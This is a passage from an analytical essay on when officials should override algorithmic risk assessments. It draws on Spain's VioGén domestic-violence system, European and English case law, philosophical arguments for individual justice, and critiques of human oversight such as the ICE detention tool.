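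Turkey could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the man might have killed her anyway. The Court considered it enough that reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. Molina Sánchez's proposal uses similar reasoning to work out how much the state should pay, whereas the Court was deciding whether the state had violated a right.

*Kurt v. Austria* (2021) is more specific about how to assess risk. In May 2012 a woman told Austrian police that her husband had raped and choked her and had been threatening to kill her and their children. The police barred him from the family home and from her parents' flat, but not from the children's school. Three days after her report, he fatally shot their eight-year-old son at the school.

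The Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, held that authorities must carry out an "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive" assessment. "Autonomous" means that the authorities must make their own assessment of the danger as well as considering the victim's perception of it. It does not mean that an officer must reach a view independently of a form. The authorities must also consider everyone at risk, including children, and keep in mind that domestic violence often recurs and gets worse.

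The Grand Chamber accepted that standard checklists of risk factors, if based on sound research, can help make an assessment complete, but it did not make them compulsory. The Austrian officers had not followed any standard procedure. The court still found, by ten votes to seven, that their assessment was adequate and that there was no violation, because they could not have foreseen a lethal attack on the boy at school from what they knew at the time.

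Neither case involved an automatic rating, so applying them to VioGén extends their reasoning. A completed form is good evidence that officers asked the right questions. But if they have learned of a grave danger that the form does not cover, and ignore it because the result was low, it is hard to call their assessment comprehensive. The "may" in paragraph 3.8 then comes close to a "must". Under *Kurt*, the duty depends on what officials could have known and requires reasonable efforts, not success. It does not support raising the rating in every case that makes an officer uneasy.

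### Why only upward

Missing a killer is worse than watching a harmless man, but this supports a one-way rule less than its advocates may think, because an agency can allow for the difference when it sets its cut-off. An agency that counts a missed attack as 19 times as bad as a needless intervention, for example, will set its cut-off at 5 per cent. An officer who then raises the rating of a woman assessed at 3 per cent, simply because a death would be so terrible, is counting the same consideration twice.

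The low cut-off reduces the evidence an officer needs. Moving from 3 per cent to 5 per cent takes a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7, whereas the required ratio would be about 32 if both errors were equally bad. An officer protecting a woman can therefore act on fairly modest evidence, which differs substantially from the view that overrides should be rare.

But the same calculation works in reverse. A reassuring sign could lower a woman's estimated risk from 8 per cent to 5 if it were about 0.6 times as common among women in danger as among the rest. If officers could identify such signs reliably, lowering her risk level would free a patrol for somebody else. So unequal harm does not by itself explain why Spain allows only upward changes.

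A better explanation is that reassuring evidence is less trustworthy than alarming evidence in domestic violence cases. A woman may play down the danger because she is afraid, depends on the man for money or hopes to save the relationship. In *Opuz* the victims withdrew their complaints because the threat was real. A violent man can behave well during a police interview. Officers also have a motive to accept reassuring evidence, since a lower risk level means fewer patrols and forms. Alarming signs can be wrong too, but an overworked officer has little reason to invent them.

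A one-way rule addresses this by letting officers raise the automatic level but not lower it. A careless or exhausted officer can still leave a woman at the level the form gave her, but cannot formally reduce her protection on a hunch. The drawback is that a careful officer with excellent grounds for lowering a level cannot do so either. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how common each sort of officer is, and the argument for it is strongest where staff are overstretched and victims are under pressure.

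An officer who wants a lower level can also get around the floor by answering a doubtful item "no" instead of "yes". Riley found that American pretrial officers adjusted their answers on employment and drug history in a similar way. The Ministerio del Interior tells officers to check their information against several sources and to avoid "not known" where they can, which makes manipulation harder but not impossible.

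### What a hundred raised cases would achieve

Suppose that VioGén rates 1,000 women as low risk, that 50 of them will suffer a serious attack, and that officers raise 100 of the 1,000 to medium. These numbers are invented to illustrate how well officers have to choose which women to raise.

| | 100 cases raised at random | 100 cases raised by skilled officers |
|---|---|---|
| Women in danger among those raised | 5 | 20 |
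| Needless raises | 95 | 80 |
| Women in danger still at low | 45 | 30 |

Finding 5 of the 50 women in danger is not evidence of the officers' judgment, because choosing 100 of the 1,000 women at random would also find 5 on average. If the officers find 20, the women whose risk level they raised are four times as likely to be in danger as the group as a whole, but the other 30 women in danger remain at the lowest level.

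Under the 19-to-1 weighting, if protection always works, random raising breaks even (95 against 95), while the skilled officers prevent harm worth 380 and cause 80. If protection stops only half of the attacks, random raising does more harm than good (47.5 against 95), while skilled raising still prevents more than twice the harm it causes (190 against 80). The protective view therefore requires that enough of the women whose assessed risk officers choose to raise really are in danger. It does not require officers to predict better than the model overall, as Meehl's comparisons did.

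Chance is too easy a standard, though. An agency that wanted to protect 100 more women could lower the cut-off, raising the rating of the 100 highest-scoring women now rated low. If the scores carry any information, that group will contain more than five women in danger. If it contains 12, officers who find 20 are adding something the form lacks, but those who find only 10 do worse than the lower cut-off would, even though they do twice as well as chance. The best policy might well combine a lower cut-off for what the form records with overrides for what it does not.

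These figures also leave out the women already rated medium risk. Protecting them takes staff time. For example, an office might spend two hours a week on each of 100 medium-risk women, 15 of whom would suffer a serious attack without protection. If two hours a week prevents half of these attacks and one hour prevents 30 per cent, the office at first prevents 7.5 attacks. If it then raises another 100 women to medium risk without hiring more staff, each of the 200 women gets one hour a week.

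When skilled officers choose the extra women, the office now covers 35 who are in danger and prevents 10.5 attacks, but when the choice is no better than random, it covers 20 and prevents 6. Cautious overrides made without skill would leave the women as a group less safe than before, even though each one looked protective to the officer who made it.

The real caseload suggests that this danger is not remote. Raising one in ten of Spain's low-risk cases would add about 8,950 to the medium level, an increase of 55 per cent. If those cases stayed there for a year, they would need some 54,000 to 72,000 extra reassessments, depending on how many had court measures in force. Under paragraph 5.7 of the instruction, officers must inform their superiors, and record the fact in VioGén, when the required measures exceed what they can provide. That record is useful to a court afterwards, but it does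 not give victims the missing protection.

Other services may be stretched as well. Bolaños (2026), in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, reported in October that the units that assess victims were overloaded or did not yet exist. An officer who treats a case as more serious achieves much less if the people who should act on it have a waiting list.

### What a higher level does to the accused

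The man in a VioGén case often has no criminal conviction. At low risk, police tell him he must be available to give a statement, and ask him to hand over his guns voluntarily if he has a licence for them. At medium risk, they also check periodically that he is obeying any court order. At high risk and above, they watch his movements and ask prosecutors to seek a tracking device. In cases of special relevance, they also make that request at medium risk.

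An officer who raises the automatic risk level could also help make it possible for police to tell the victim that the man already appears in VioGén. Police may tell her this if other women have reported him for violence in the past five years and the case meets further conditions. One of these is a risk level of high, extreme, or medium with special relevance.

Judges, not police, decide on restraining orders and tracking devices, which is an important safeguard. But the judge in the Escarramán case relied on the police rating, and there is no reason to expect a high rating to carry less weight than a low one. The reporting rules make this worse for the accused, because police send the result of a reassessment to the judge and prosecutor only if the risk level has gone up. A court that was told in March that a man had become more dangerous may not be told in June that his risk level has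 fallen.

Supporters of protective overrides can point to *Opuz*, where the Court held that a perpetrator's rights cannot take precedence over a victim's rights to life and to physical and mental integrity. That argument is strong when officials know of years of violence, but weaker when they are unsure whether the man is dangerous at all. *Kurt* accordingly requires protective measures to be proportionate to the risk and to respect the accused's own rights. Extra phone calls to a woman hardly affect the accused, so officers need little evidence to justify them. They need more evidence for surveillance and much more for detention. A rule that allows only upward overrides is reasonable for patrols but would be hard to defend for detention, because each needless override would put someone in jail.

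An upward override lasts only until the next VPER, which makes the ban on lowering less rigid. The new VPER produces a new automatic level, and the officer has to decide again whether to go above it, so a mistaken raise to medium may last only 30 days. An error lasts longer when the form itself keeps producing the wrong level. The officer can correct a false answer, but if VioGén rates a man as medium at every reassessment because of an answer that the officer knows to be true but misleading, the officer cannot lower the level. The woman then keeps protection she may not need, and the man remains under suspicion.

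An agency could fix this and still keep officers from lowering the risk level on their own. Officers could propose a lower level in writing, and a specialist who does not share their workload could decide. This would add some delay but preserve most of the protection against careless or self-interested lowering. Spain already applies similar reasoning when it lets police close cases based on facts that others can verify.

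### The dispute in late 2026

VioGén had 106,992 active cases at the end of October 2026, up from 104,770 a year earlier, a figure given in IAEST's *Violencia de género. Octubre 2025* (2025), a bulletin from Aragon's statistics office. About 84 per cent were rated low risk and just under 1 per cent high or extreme. On 9 October the Madrid regional government asked the interior ministry to urgently review the system and its algorithms. López Quiroga (2026), in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*, reports that it objected that too few cases reach the top two levels. It also pointed out that police had rated four of the eight women killed in the region as low risk, according to Herrera Nieto (2026), in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén tras cuatro crímenes machistas*. Europa Press' *La Comunidad de Madrid llega al 25N con siete mujeres asesinadas* (2026) put the number killed at seven in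 late November, so the count is unsettled.

Four deaths among women rated low risk are weak evidence that the algorithm ranks women badly. Nationally, low-risk cases outnumber all the others by about five to one. Even if a woman rated low risk faced only a fifth of the risk of a woman at a higher level, roughly half of the killings among women in the system would still be in the low-risk group because it is so large. A fair test would compare the rate of killings at each level and account for the protection that women at higher levels receive.

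VioGén also gives a separate warning for potentially lethal violence, which is missing from the complaint about the top levels. Elia counts 14,037 cases with this warning, known as cases of special relevance, in October. That is more than 13 times the number of cases at high or extreme risk, so most of them must be at lower levels. Officers could have reason to look harder at those cases, but the warning is based on the form's own indicators, so it is not the kind of outside sign that paragraph 3.8 requires for an override.

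Raising risk levels would help protect only some of the women who are killed. Partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain by 23 November. Of these women, 13 had previously reported violence, and eight had restraining orders in force. The police probably had no risk level to raise for most of those who had not reported violence, and for the eight with orders the problem may have been enforcement. Molina Sánchez lists several ways in which protection fails even when police use VioGén, including missing information, a badly designed tool, measures that officers do not carry out and breaches that a tracking device fails to detect. An upward override can compensate for a gap in the form, but it does not ensure that officers carry out the patrols.

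By 1 December the year's toll had reached at least 50. That day the acting interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, announced a new police assessment for VioGén with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control (RTVE, *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"*, 2026). *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that officials have drawn up new risk factors after studying dozens of murders and attempted murders, and that the next government will have to put the protocol into effect.

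If the next government keeps paragraph 3.8 as it stands, the new form will also change what officers may override for. They will no longer be able to raise the level because of a sign that has become an indicator, since the form will already reflect it. That is an improvement if the new weights are right, because the sign will count equally for every woman who has it, whichever officer is on duty. If the weights are too low, officers will see the danger recorded on the form but will have no formal power to raise the level because of it.

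## The case for judging each person individually

The arguments for rare overrides and for protective ones both rest on the results of overriding, either more accurate predictions or less harm. The third view is that officials owe each person a decision based on that person's own circumstances, and not only on what happened to people with similar records. Officials must therefore always be free to depart from the recommendation and must genuinely consider doing so.

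### Equity as the correction of a rule

Aristotle, in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, gives the classic version of the argument. Laws are general, but human conduct varies too much for any general statement to be right every time. A legislator therefore lays down what holds in most cases, knowing that it will fail in some. When it does fail, whoever applies the law should decide as the legislator would have done if present. Aristotle calls this correction equity. He compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to follow the outline of each stone. (Writers on public services often use the word differently. For Raaphorst, in *Sociological imagination to understand equity and equality in public service delivery*, it means treating unlike cases differently to achieve equal outcomes.)

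Under Aristotle's test, officials may not correct a rule just because they dislike it. For a risk tool, the people who designed it and set its cut-offs are in the legislator's position. If they never thought about juvenile records, the judge in C.W.'s bail case could fill the gap by asking what they would have wanted. But if they left those records out on purpose, perhaps because they thought childhood offences should not count against adults, a judge who counted the record would be overruling them.

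Aristotle's argument about exceptions to laws fits an algorithm's recommendation better than its risk score. A 10 per cent risk already allows for the 90 people in 100 who will do no harm, so a harmless person with that score is not an exception to the forecast. The recommendation is more like a law, because it turns "10 per cent" into "detain" or "release" for everybody in the group.

### Individual justice

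Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, applies a similar idea to algorithms. He defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it. He distinguishes it from consistency, accuracy, and fairness in the sense of non-discrimination.

Suppose 100 defendants give identical answers on a risk form, the tool estimates that each has a 10 per cent chance of committing a violent offence, and 10 of them later commit one. The tool was accurate about the group and treated its members consistently, and race and sex need not have affected the result. Yet nobody has considered anything about any of the defendants beyond their answers on the form. Adding questions would divide them into smaller groups, but the tool would still give each defendant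 a group's rate.

An official who looks at all 100 may treat people with the same record differently, be harsher to some social groups than others, and predict worse than the tool did. Binns accepts that individual justice has to coexist with other kinds of justice. He also warns that officials would create a new inequity if they applied their judgement unevenly, giving some people real attention and relying only on the score for others.

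Nobody could give every decision close individual attention. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes considering individualisation, uncertainty and harm when testing a rule derived from data. A crude rule with uncertain predictions may be tolerable for issuing parking permits, but it would be very hard to defend for removing a child from its parents.

The claim to individual treatment is strongest in punishment. *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* argues that people have good reason to want punishment to depend on what they chose to do, not on factors they cannot influence. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, thinks that making tools such as COMPAS fairer does not address this concern. She relies on negative retributivism, the theory that the state must not punish people more than they deserve, and concludes that it rules out punishing people based on a prediction. If she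 is right, the power to override a prediction is not enough, because sentencing should not use predictions at all.

### The rule against fettering discretion

English public law contains a more modest version of the same idea. When Parliament gives a public body a discretion, the body must not bind itself so rigidly that it stops exercising that discretion. Lawyers call this "fettering" discretion, and the leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). A 1966 Act allowed the Board of Trade to make grants towards new industrial plant. The Board decided not to make grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million in three years on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each.

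The company lost on this point. Lord Reid saw nothing wrong with a policy precise enough to be called a rule, provided the authority was always willing to listen to "anyone with something new to say". It did not have to hold an oral hearing. He drew on a 1919 judgment that contrasted a tribunal that tells applicants its policy and hears whether there is anything exceptional in their case with one that refuses to hear a whole class of applications. The officials had done enough by carefully considering everything British Oxygen put to them.

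Viscount Dilhorne agreed with the result but wondered about the reasoning. He thought it rather pointless for the Board to have to consider applications that were bound to fail under its policy, although people could still ask it to change the policy.

If a risk tool replaces the £25 limit, an agency may tell its officials to follow the tool in ordinary cases but may not tell them to follow it regardless of what anyone says. This is compatible with the case for rare overrides, because Lord Reid was concerned with when an official should listen, and the broken-leg rule concerns when an official should depart from a model. An official could listen to everyone and still rarely depart from the tool's recommendation.

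"Something new" would naturally include a fact the tool does not use or a mistake in its inputs. It could also include an argument about the tool as a whole. Lord Reid thought an authority may sometimes have to hear a substantial argument for changing its policy, and a defence lawyer might have such an argument if the tool's scores were out of date.

A cap on overrides, like Virginia's 15 per cent limit for pretrial officers, is harder to reconcile with the rule against fettering. If an officer at an English body with such a cap refused to consider a defendant's new evidence because the officer had no overrides left, that would look very much like fettering. A cap that only prompted a supervisor to review the officer's work would be safer.

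The rule is of little practical use to people who do not know what information the official already has. British Oxygen knew about the £25 limit because the Board had mentioned it in a letter. A defendant who has never seen the answers on the form cannot tell whether the official already knows about an old conviction or a new job. The rule also applies only where the official has discretion, which would not be the case if Parliament wrote the cut-off into the statute.

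### What a human decision adds

Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, uses a passage from Plato's *Laws* to argue that the way officials reach a decision has a value of its own. In the passage, a doctor who treats slaves prescribes by trial and error and rushes off without explaining anything, while a doctor who treats free citizens asks about the illness, explains it, and prescribes nothing until the patient consents. Most people would prefer the second doctor even if both cured the same number of patients.

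Tasioulas is writing about machines that would replace judges, not machines that advise them. An official advised by a machine can still provide what Tasioulas fears losing, but only by seriously considering the recommendation before deciding, rather than signing whatever the tool proposes.

The most familiar benefit is the chance to be heard. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* says the law treats meeting a human decision-maker as essential to "the feeling of being heard". Tasioulas points out that people may want their day in court even when they expect to lose. The law professor Aziz Huq is more skeptical. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he observes that there may be little dignity in standing before a powerful stranger who airs your failings and hurriedly ranks you. Some people might well prefer an impersonal machine.

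A human decision-maker can also give reasons that justify a decision, rather than only explain how it came about. Tasioulas mentions a system for telling wolves from huskies that turned out to rely on snow in the background of the pictures. The snow explains the system's answers but doesn't justify calling a dog a wolf. Similarly, Kentucky's table added a point for lacking means of support, which could explain a defendant's high score without showing that he ought to be in jail.

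Tasioulas also holds that the reasons given for a decision must be the ones that actually produced it. An official who accepts a score and then writes a justification has given the person something closer to an excuse. A rule that makes officials explain only their departures from the algorithm's recommendation is therefore incomplete, because people deserve real reasons when the official follows the recommendation too.

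Officials can also show mercy, which means leniency out of compassion towards someone they could properly treat more harshly. Mercy does not always require an override. Tasioulas notes that sentencing guidelines can themselves make repentance a ground for a lighter sentence.

Finally, a human official can answer for the result. A judge is responsible for one decision about one person, while the responsibility of the people who build and adopt a tool is spread over everyone it affects. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even when they knew the judge might make more errors, though Dhami would choose the algorithm. Tasioulas thinks the offenders' preference has some merit, but he leaves open how much accuracy is worth giving up for it.

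None of these benefits depends on officials predicting better than the model, and most do not require an override. An official can listen to the person, follow the recommendation, explain why and take responsibility. The need to hear people, give them reasons and answer for the decision justifies leaving it with an official. Mercy can also justify a different outcome, even when the forecast has not changed.

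A hearing is a sham if it can never change the outcome, but some of the changes will be mistakes. If officials hear 1,000 people and depart from the recommendation in 40 cases, improving the outcome in 18 and making it worse in 22, the result is a net increase of four mistakes. That may be acceptable in a benefits office in return for 1,000 genuine hearings. It is much harder to justify when police assess a violent man, because he gets the hearing and his partner may suffer the mistake. His willingness to accept a higher risk of error in return for being heard doesn't entitle him to accept that risk for her.

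### Two fathers on probation

An invented case can test the main objections. Paul and Martin are on probation for theft, and each has missed three appointments. A tool estimates that each has a 40 per cent risk of stealing again and recommends sending both back to prison. Paul tells his officer that he missed the appointments because his daughter is dying. The officer doesn't dispute the estimate, but she thinks prison would be cruel, so she overrides the recommendation. Martin's daughter is dying too. He is frightened and bad at talking to officials, so he doesn't mention her, and another officer follows the recommendation.

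One objection is that human judgement also generalises. If Paul's officer had argued that a devoted father was bound to settle down, she would have been relying on other fathers she had known, a smaller and less carefully recorded sample than the tool's. Solove and Matsumi (2024) respond to the wider complaint that humans are flawed too. They argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and that relying on quantifiable data to the neglect of everything else changes the nature of the decision. This is a good defence of what Paul's officer did, because she was not making a forecast, but it would not help an official who simply thinks the 40 per cent is too high.

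Huq also discusses the distinction between predictions and findings about the past. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that it is blue now, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both have good grounds for their belief, but only the friend's belief depends on what the screen was showing. Courts want evidence like the friend's before they blame someone. An officer deciding whether a man choked his wife needs her account, a medical report or a witness, and it would be outrageous to rely on how often similar men choke their wives. To estimate whether he will do it again, though, the officer can only use what other people have done. Huq adds that an agency can feed individual evidence into a machine.

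The case for individual judgement is therefore strong when establishing what happened and deciding what to do about it, but much weaker for the step in between, estimating a probability, where Meehl's evidence applies.

The second objection is that like cases should be treated alike. If Martin had no dying daughter, the two cases would differ in a way that matters, so equality would not require the same result. Tasioulas makes this point against writers who regard departures from a rule as "noise", or unwanted variation. A departure made for a good reason is not noise. But Martin does have a dying daughter, and no theory of equity makes it fair that he is going to prison because he kept quiet and Paul did not.

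Refusing mercy to Paul would make the two men equal but help nobody. It would be better to require every officer to ask about family circumstances before sending anyone back to prison, and to treat a dying child as a ground for leniency. That would help Martin, but it would also turn mercy into a rule, and Aristotle observed that general rules fail to fit some cases. Sooner or later an officer will meet a man who missed his appointments to sit with the grandmother who raised him, and the rule will not cover him.

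English courts have tolerated some inequality to preserve individual judgement. *Consistency in Administrative Law* discusses two men, Robinson and Hickey, who claimed compensation for miscarriages of justice. Hickey's criminal record was not as bad as Robinson's. The High Court nevertheless held in 2003 that the assessor could make the deductions he thought right and did not have to follow an award he disagreed with. To be consistent, he would have had to repeat what he saw as a mistake. That reasoning does little to help Martin, though, because his officer never considered the fact that mattered.

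### A right to a better machine

Huq's own proposal is the most serious challenge to this view. He finds no general justification for a right to a human decision, which European data protection law has adopted in one form. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

In statistics, a tool is calibrated if about 10 per cent of the people it gives a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous turn out to be dangerous, and the same holds for every other score. This is not enough, because a tool that gave everybody the average rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying who is dangerous. The right Huq describes is broader than calibration in this sense, and includes due process, privacy and equality.

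Huq considers a story told by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. The story makes human review for everyone appealing, but Huq replies that people with bad claims will ask for review too, and that reviewers will believe some of them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved.

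Suppose that a housing agency's tool refuses 500 people, 50 of them wrongly, and that a human reviewer decides 80 per cent of appeals correctly, whether the refusal was right or wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

| Who appeals | Wrong refusals that remain | New wrong grants | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 people wrongly refused, 90 rightly refused | 42 | 18 | 60 |
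| 40 people wrongly refused, 60 rightly refused | 18 | 12 | 30 |

Whether the same fairly competent reviewer adds errors or removes many depends on who appeals. An agency might want the appeals even when they raise the total number of errors to 60. They correct 8 wrong refusals but add 18 wrong grants, which is worthwhile if leaving an eligible person without housing help is more than 2.25 times as bad as helping an ineligible one. Huq would point out that a wrong grant may take a home from another family in need, so the ratio is not obviously that high.

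Huq would rather spend the money on auditing and repairing the tool, which helps everyone it misjudges, including those who never complain. This is persuasive as a long-term policy, but it does little for Catherine Taylor, who needs somewhere to live before the next audit. Individual complaints also help auditors find a tool's faults, as Huq accepts.

Better calibration would not help Paul or Martin either, because 40 per cent may be the right figure for both. Whether a thief should be in prison while his daughter dies is a moral question, and Huq himself says that machines should not make decisions that involve morally charged judgements. This is a large concession because most decisions about prison, children or protection from violence involve much more than a prediction, though New York's bail law came close to leaving the judge only a prediction to make.

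Huq also thinks mercy is a poor basis for a right to a human decision, since nobody is entitled to mercy. Paul could answer that he claims only a right to put his case to someone able to show mercy. British Oxygen similarly had no right to a grant, but the Board still had to listen to its case.

A right to be heard most helps people who know they have it and can explain themselves. Martin is neither confident nor articulate, so his case remains difficult. To treat him as an individual, his officer would have to ask why he missed the appointments before acting on the recommendation, and have enough time to listen to the answer.

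## The case against relying on overrides as a safeguard

The views so far all depend on officials overriding the tool well, whether they do it only when the tool has missed a rare but decisive fact, to give a woman more protection, or after hearing from the person affected. Critics of human oversight doubt that officials can do this reliably. They also think the power to override often gives an agency an excuse for a bad tool instead of a way to correct it, because the agency can answer any complaint by saying that a person makes the final decision.

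### Green's argument

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the fullest case against relying on overrides as a safeguard. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings and sorted them by their approach to human oversight. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as European data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

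Green then asks whether people can do what these policies expect. Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't affect most risk tools in courts and child welfare, because a person already makes the final decision there. Elsewhere, the restrictions give agencies a reason to add someone who approves whatever the algorithm recommends.

Override policies rely on officials to tell good recommendations from bad ones. In most of the research Green reviews, people do this poorly, and their overrides usually make predictions less accurate. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

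Under guidance on meaningful involvement, officials should also understand the tool and weigh all the relevant information. But explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, persists even when people have been told to verify that output. Green also sees a mismatch in the task, because agencies usually adopt a tool that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

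Green thinks a useless check not only wastes time but also makes people comfortable with tools they should reject. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers. When people objected, the service described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that a human had to review.

Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores at sentencing if they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the scores. Green calls this circular, since a tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them and is pointless if it is never allowed to. This is harsh, because a score could properly affect other sentences without having affected this one. Green's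 criticism of the remedy is more convincing. The court required a list of concerns to accompany the scores, but left judges to work out how far to discount scores it also considered useful.

Green concludes that an agency should improve a tool or stop using it if the agency trusts the tool only when people override it often, or if the tool ignores something essential to the decision. This conclusion is too strong when the missing facts are rare. No agency can add a question for every unusual fact that might matter, and a tool that works in 990 cases out of 1,000 isn't made bad by needing people to handle the other 10.

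Green would require an agency to justify a high-stakes tool in writing before using it. Green would rule out some uses from the start, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. It could rely mostly on a well-tested tool for a decision that is close to a pure prediction, as bail was under New York's law. Where officials must balance a prediction against other factors, they would decide without the tool unless research showed that it helped.

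The agency would also have to show that people can oversee the tool. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and continued monitoring once the tool is in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

### Who takes the blame

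Someone who could have overridden a machine is easy to blame when it goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The Observer column *Moral crumple zones* gives the examples of the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber car.

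Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man solely because of a wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the people using it. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers did do a poor job, since a match from a system with that error rate cannot justify an arrest. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, but Green would put more of the responsibility on the chief and the companies, who decided that Detroit would have the system.

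Officials do not always take the blame for a bad outcome. Kentucky's judges may have become more lenient because the legislature's recommendation protected them from blame, and a Spanish court ordered the state to pay after Stefany González Escarramán's death. Officials can usually share the blame if they followed a recommendation, but not if they overrode it. They therefore have most to fear when they override a recommendation to detain, because the public is likely to hear about it if the person they release hurts someone. This makes overrides a poor protection for people whom a tool wrongly rates as dangerous.

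In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that policymakers should regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of carelessly adding a person to it. They warn that policymakers fall into a "MABA-MABA trap" when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human. The name comes from engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

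The first step in the remedy is to decide what the human is for, and Crootof and colleagues describe a wide range of possible roles. An official who is there to catch errors needs time, information and some skill at spotting them. If the purpose is to give someone a hearing, the official needs the power to act on what they hear, but need not predict better than the model. Evidence that people miss a model's errors is therefore a serious problem for an agency that has promised the public error correction, but it leaves much of Tasioulas's case for human judges intact.

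An official can also fail because of how somebody else designed the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies such failures, attributes many of them to causes outside the person's control, and urges lawmakers to avoid making that person a scapegoat.

### The tool that stopped recommending release

The best evidence that an override can do little to protect people comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The law requires ICE to detain some immigrants. For others, ICE must decide case by case whether they are dangerous or likely to abscond, and it can detain them, set a bond of at least $1,500 or release them on conditions.

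ICE has used the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide since January 2013. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how the tool adds up points to rate a person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. At first it could recommend detention without bond, detention with bond, release or a decision by a supervisor. The officer agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

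ICE later removed the two lenient recommendations. The tool stopped recommending bond in about February 2015, under President Obama, and release in about June 2017, under President Trump, according to a court declaration from the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020). Defense One (2018) reported that the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, said it had removed "release" to bring the process into line with a presidential order on immigration enforcement. An ICE spokesman pointed out that staff could still override the tool (Above the Law, *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool*, 2018), which is the kind of excuse that worries Green.

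Officers' power to override the tool did little to prevent detention. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations and made it refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and Hausman found that releases fell by half. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors counteracted that increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release.

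An example with invented numbers, chosen to fit this pattern, shows why a small rise in overrides made so little difference.

| Recommendation | Cases before | Released before | Cases after | Released after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | 700 | 7 | 910 | 18 |
| Supervisor decides | 270 | 81 | 90 | 27 |
| Release | 30 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 45 |

Officers here override 2 per cent of recommendations to detain, up from 1 per cent, yet releases fall from 100 to 45. To keep releases at 100, they would have had to override 73 of the 910 recommendations to detain, or 8 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the override rate would think the safeguard had become stronger.

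While the tool could still recommend release, ICE officers rejected that recommendation well over half the time, but they virtually never rejected a recommendation to detain. Hausman knows of no court where judges have been so unwilling to reject detention recommendations. He suggests the reason may be that officers lack independence, since they answer to supervisors and judges do not.

The overrides may have helped make the tool harsher. Koulish and Evans examined 33,413 cases from the New York area between 2013 and 2019. For people the tool rated a low risk to the public, supervisors overrode about 15 per cent of recommendations in February 2017 and almost 40 per cent in May. The rate dropped quickly in June, when the tool stopped recommending release. ICE had said it judged the tool partly by how often staff overrode it, so the tool's designers could improve its apparent performance by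 making it recommend what staff already wanted.

Koulish and Evans conclude that officers in effect trained the algorithm. The timing is consistent with this, but it does not prove that the overrides caused the redesign. In February 2017, officers received new enforcement instructions to treat all immigration violations alike, which could explain both the overrides and the redesign.

Above the Law attributes a tripling of detentions in 2017 to the change in recommendations. The change cannot have caused this alone, because a fall in the release rate from 10 to 5 per cent raises the detention rate only from about 90 to 95 per cent. ICE was also bringing in many more low-risk people. Hausman's smaller estimate is more credible, although he could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from the effect of changes made to the flight-risk scores at the same time.

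The department's inspector general later criticised ICE for explaining its releases badly. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining, or about 3 per cent. In a sample of 266 of those releases, 190 lacked sufficient justification. The office that oversaw the tool had closed in January 2017, and ICE had not reassigned its duties. So when ICE removed the release recommendation five months later, no office was responsible for checking how staff used the tool.

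### Human review and the federal AI rules

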